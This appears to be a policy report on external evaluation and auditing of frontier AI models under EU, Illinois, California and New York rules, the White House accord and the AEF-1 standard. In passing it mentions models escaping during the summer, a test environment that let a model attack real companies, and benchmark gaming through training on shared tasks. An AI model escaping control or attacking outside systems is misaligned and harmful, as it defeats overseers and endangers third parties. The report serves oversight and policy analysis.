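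A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been fully assessed. The developer judges this from benchmark scores and known differences between the two models. The exception saves effort on a smaller or slightly modified model. But benchmarks are better at detecting new abilities than new behaviour, and a fault in behaviour led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

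Second, the developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked early for qualified ones, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release indefinitely, but a developer that offers unattractive terms might benefit when nobody applies.

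METR takes no fees, so it would easily pass the financial part of the Code's independence test. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably fail. Accenture would probably pass as a whole, but Faculty on its own might not. The Code sets no percentage of income above which a firm is too dependent on one client.

Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, including its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. The exception for models no riskier than an earlier one applies here too.

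The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Every other arrangement in the table depends on an evaluator that the developer has chosen or agreed to admit. The Commission can use this power when a developer's documents leave it unsure whether the company has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, but it doesn't have to test every new model.

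### What Illinois will audit

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with the laws of California and New York and confirms that neither state requires independent audits.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audit for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, reviews risks before release, secures its models and uses third parties to assess the risks.

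The developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. In the report, the auditor must also explain its methods and how it handled conflicts of interest.

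Such an audit could settle questions that outsiders can't answer now. For example, an auditor with OpenAI's internal records could check, without running GPT-6 Astra, whether the company had specified adequate safeguards for the model before continuing work on it in August 2026.

The developer writes the framework, so a vague or lenient one is easier to pass. The developer can also change the framework during the year if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Act requires the developer to describe how it uses outside model testing but sets no minimum amount, so a developer could describe very little and still receive a clean audit.

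The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records can undermine the evaluator's independence or credibility. Such restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to prove later that it saw what it described.

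Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The Illinois Act does not expressly allow auditors to say publicly whether their findings depend on the removed material, something METR could do after its study of Anthropic. State officials are entitled to a copy, but it may have the same redactions.

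In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case, and the state's Act gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue. The EU can fine a developer that breaks its AI Act up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

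The Act also protects employees who tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. It doesn't list outside evaluators or the auditor among those who can receive a protected report. An employee in Tomek Korbak's position at OpenAI therefore could not rely on this provision to protect conversations with METR, though other employment laws might help.

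### May the Illinois auditor sell other services?

The Act doesn't clearly forbid an auditor from selling other services to a developer it audits. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act doesn't define that phrase. It allows payment for the audit as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. It has no list of forbidden services like the one Congress wrote for company auditors after Enron.

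If "financial interest" means only ownership, an auditor could sell the developer monitoring software or consulting in the same year. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written by the law firm McDermott before the bill became law, interprets the ban more broadly, as allowing no financial interest between the two except payment for the service. Under that interpretation, a large consulting contract would be hard to defend. The attorney general or a court may have to decide which reading is right.

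If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, that stake would disqualify Goodfire from auditing Anthropic on either reading, but not from auditing OpenAI. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be doubtful on McDermott's reading but might be acceptable on the narrower one. Irregular and OpenAI share an investor, but that alone gives neither company an interest in the other. The ban applies to the auditing firm itself. If a member of its staff held shares in the developer, the report would have to disclose the conflict, but the Act wouldn't automatically exclude the firm.

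The Act also does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, so the hope of being rehired still gives auditors a reason to be lenient. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, which reduces the risk that they grow too familiar with a client, but neither Illinois nor California requires rotation.

### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show technical expertise and explain the tests and methods it would use. It may charge the developer a market rate, as long as its pay doesn't depend on its findings.

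The law states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. But if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. That gives developers a modest reason to seek an audit, and perhaps a reason to look for an undemanding one.

SB 813 is more open to model testing than Illinois's law. The state will judge applicants on their ability to assess an AI system's risks, and applicants need not offer legal compliance audits. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending or removing an approved organisation, and consider lapses in cybersecurity when it does so. Depending on how it writes that procedure, the agency could act against an evaluator whose test environment let a model attack real companies, as Irregular's did.

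The companion law, AB 1405, covers a narrower kind of work. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text published by CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can hack a network would probably fall outside this definition, so METR or Irregular could continue such tests without registering.

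AB 1405 has the clearest ban on self-review of any law in the table, for the audits it covers. An auditor may not assess a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. If Apollo helped OpenAI rebuild a monitor that state law required, Apollo could not then do a covered audit of that monitor. Apollo could still sell OpenAI something unrelated, unless the sale would reasonably be expected to impair Apollo's independence.

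AB 1405 also restricts job moves. An auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client on the matter under audit in the previous 12 months, and nobody taking part in the audit may negotiate for a job with the client. The final law dropped an earlier provision that would have barred auditors from joining the client for a year afterwards, so they can start looking for a job there as soon as they finish the audit.

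Under AB 1405, licensed accountants count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards are detailed and backed by penalties, and few AI evaluators are bound by anything similar. But accountants developed them mainly for financial work, and a licence doesn't show that someone can spot a weak test of a model's biological knowledge. AB 1405 separately requires the audit team to have the necessary expertise, but a licensed accountant can also satisfy that rule by following professional standards.

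### New York and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's earlier law on frontier models, it requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). This disclosure may embarrass a developer that uses few outside evaluators into using more, but neither law requires it to.

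President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord goes further than New York's law but has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies pledged to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. OpenAI counts its November agreements with four evaluators towards meeting the accord, but it had promised embedded evaluators before the signing, so the pledge may have changed little. Nobody has the authority to rule that work like Goodfire's does not count as an independent audit.

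### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. AEF-1 is the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and says it follows the standard in every model assessment. Several other evaluators have adopted it.

Under AEF-1, evaluators should obtain enough access and disclose when they don't. SecureBio requests a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports state which versions it tested and for how long. It also says when it thinks its access was too limited to judge a risk.

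AEF-1 allows companies to pay the independent evaluators that assess them, as the laws in Illinois and California do. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment. It refuses money that depends on the results, does not let developers control its work, and discloses its funding and any other conflicts of interest.

The evaluator chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public report. The developer sees the report first and can point out confidential business information, but it can't remove a result just for being unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions affect its conclusions. METR had less freedom with its June post about GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had to approve the post.

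SecureBio adds some practices of its own. It keeps a private set of tasks and regularly compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the tasks it shares. A much better score on the shared tasks would suggest that the developer had trained on them. When disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that readers don't have to rely on a few lines in a system card.

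The weakness of AEF-1 is that evaluators adopt it but developers control access to the models. SecureBio can insist on controlling what it writes about Anthropic's August risk report, but that does the public little good if Anthropic refuses to let it publish. An evaluator could refuse such terms, but it would then learn nothing about the model, and the developer might hire someone less demanding.

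Governments have also begun to issue guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers non-binding advice to third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the EU, Britain and the United States. Common methods would make it easier to compare evaluators' results. They would also help define the "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois requires audits to follow, since frontier AI has no settled equivalent of the rules accountants use.

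### Proposals that are not in force

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law on frontier AI. Illinois law already says the state can let developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override the state laws regardless of this condition.

A second proposal is accreditation, in which an official body checks an auditor's competence before anyone relies on its work. California's approval scheme under SB 813 will be a voluntary form of this. Registration under AB 1405 will be compulsory for covered audits, but the state will mostly publish what auditors report about themselves. Neither law requires every evaluator of frontier models to earn a licence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*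 (2026) considers how a fuller system might select qualified organisations and pay them from a fund.

Initial accreditation can't show whether an auditor later does careful work. In American company auditing, a public board regularly inspects audit firms and can discipline them. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created something similar for AI. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems and set procedures for suspending or terminating an auditor's registration. The final law omitted the commission and gave an existing agency a smaller task.

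AB 1405 lets the agency investigate when someone reports a violation. But the audit report goes to the client, which is unlikely to complain that the audit was too lenient. The auditor's staff may be the only other people who know it was, and the law protects them if they report it. Routine inspections would be more reliable because they wouldn't depend on a whistleblower.

### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

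Supporters of a mandate point out that developers can withdraw voluntary access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compiles research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The summer's escapes strengthened the political case for a mandate. MLex (2026) reported in September that policymakers increasingly don't want companies to grade their own safety, and described California's two laws as groundwork for later audit requirements.

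Illinois partly solves the problem of access. From 2028, a developer must have an auditor and give it the necessary records, but can replace an auditor it dislikes the following year. The EU's power to send in its own experts is stronger protection, if the Commission uses it. The EU Code protects access only while a developer remains a signatory. California's laws and the accord give evaluators no right of access, and AEF-1 can't provide one.

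Critics reply that a compulsory audit may turn into box-ticking. This risk is greatest under the Illinois Act, because a developer can satisfy the auditor by keeping good records of weak tests. The Act's requirement to assess internal controls helps a little, since a capable auditor could report that nobody senior had the power to stop a release. AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they did not examine and any serious gaps in their access, which would help readers recognise a superficial audit. The EU Code addresses the objection most directly by calling for outsiders to evaluate the model.

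The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative told lawmakers that a register without objective standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, answered that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. The Chamber was right that a register can't show which auditors are good, but that is a better reason to write standards before 2029 than to leave auditors unregulated. SB 813 gives the state a year's head start on the register.

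Another fear is that large firms will capture the system. Big developers could shape the rules, and SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These engineers know the technology best, but they also have an interest in tests their employers can pass. Large consultancies and accountancy firms could also crowd out specialist nonprofits. In Illinois an auditor can show competence by having experience employing or contracting with frontier safety specialists, so a big firm could enter the market by hiring a few. AB 1405's ban on self-review limits one abuse by such firms, but no American law in the table limits how much of an auditor's income can come from a single developer.

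The shortage of qualified people matters more for some rules than for others. Perhaps ten companies will need an Illinois audit each year, and lawyers, accountants and security specialists can do much of the work. Independent tests of every major model would be far harder to staff, because each release needs experts in several kinds of risk at short notice. The EU Code allows for this shortage by making an exception for developers who search for qualified evaluators and find none. A regulator could make the exception harder to abuse by requiring developers to publish the terms they offered and the names of the evaluators who declined.
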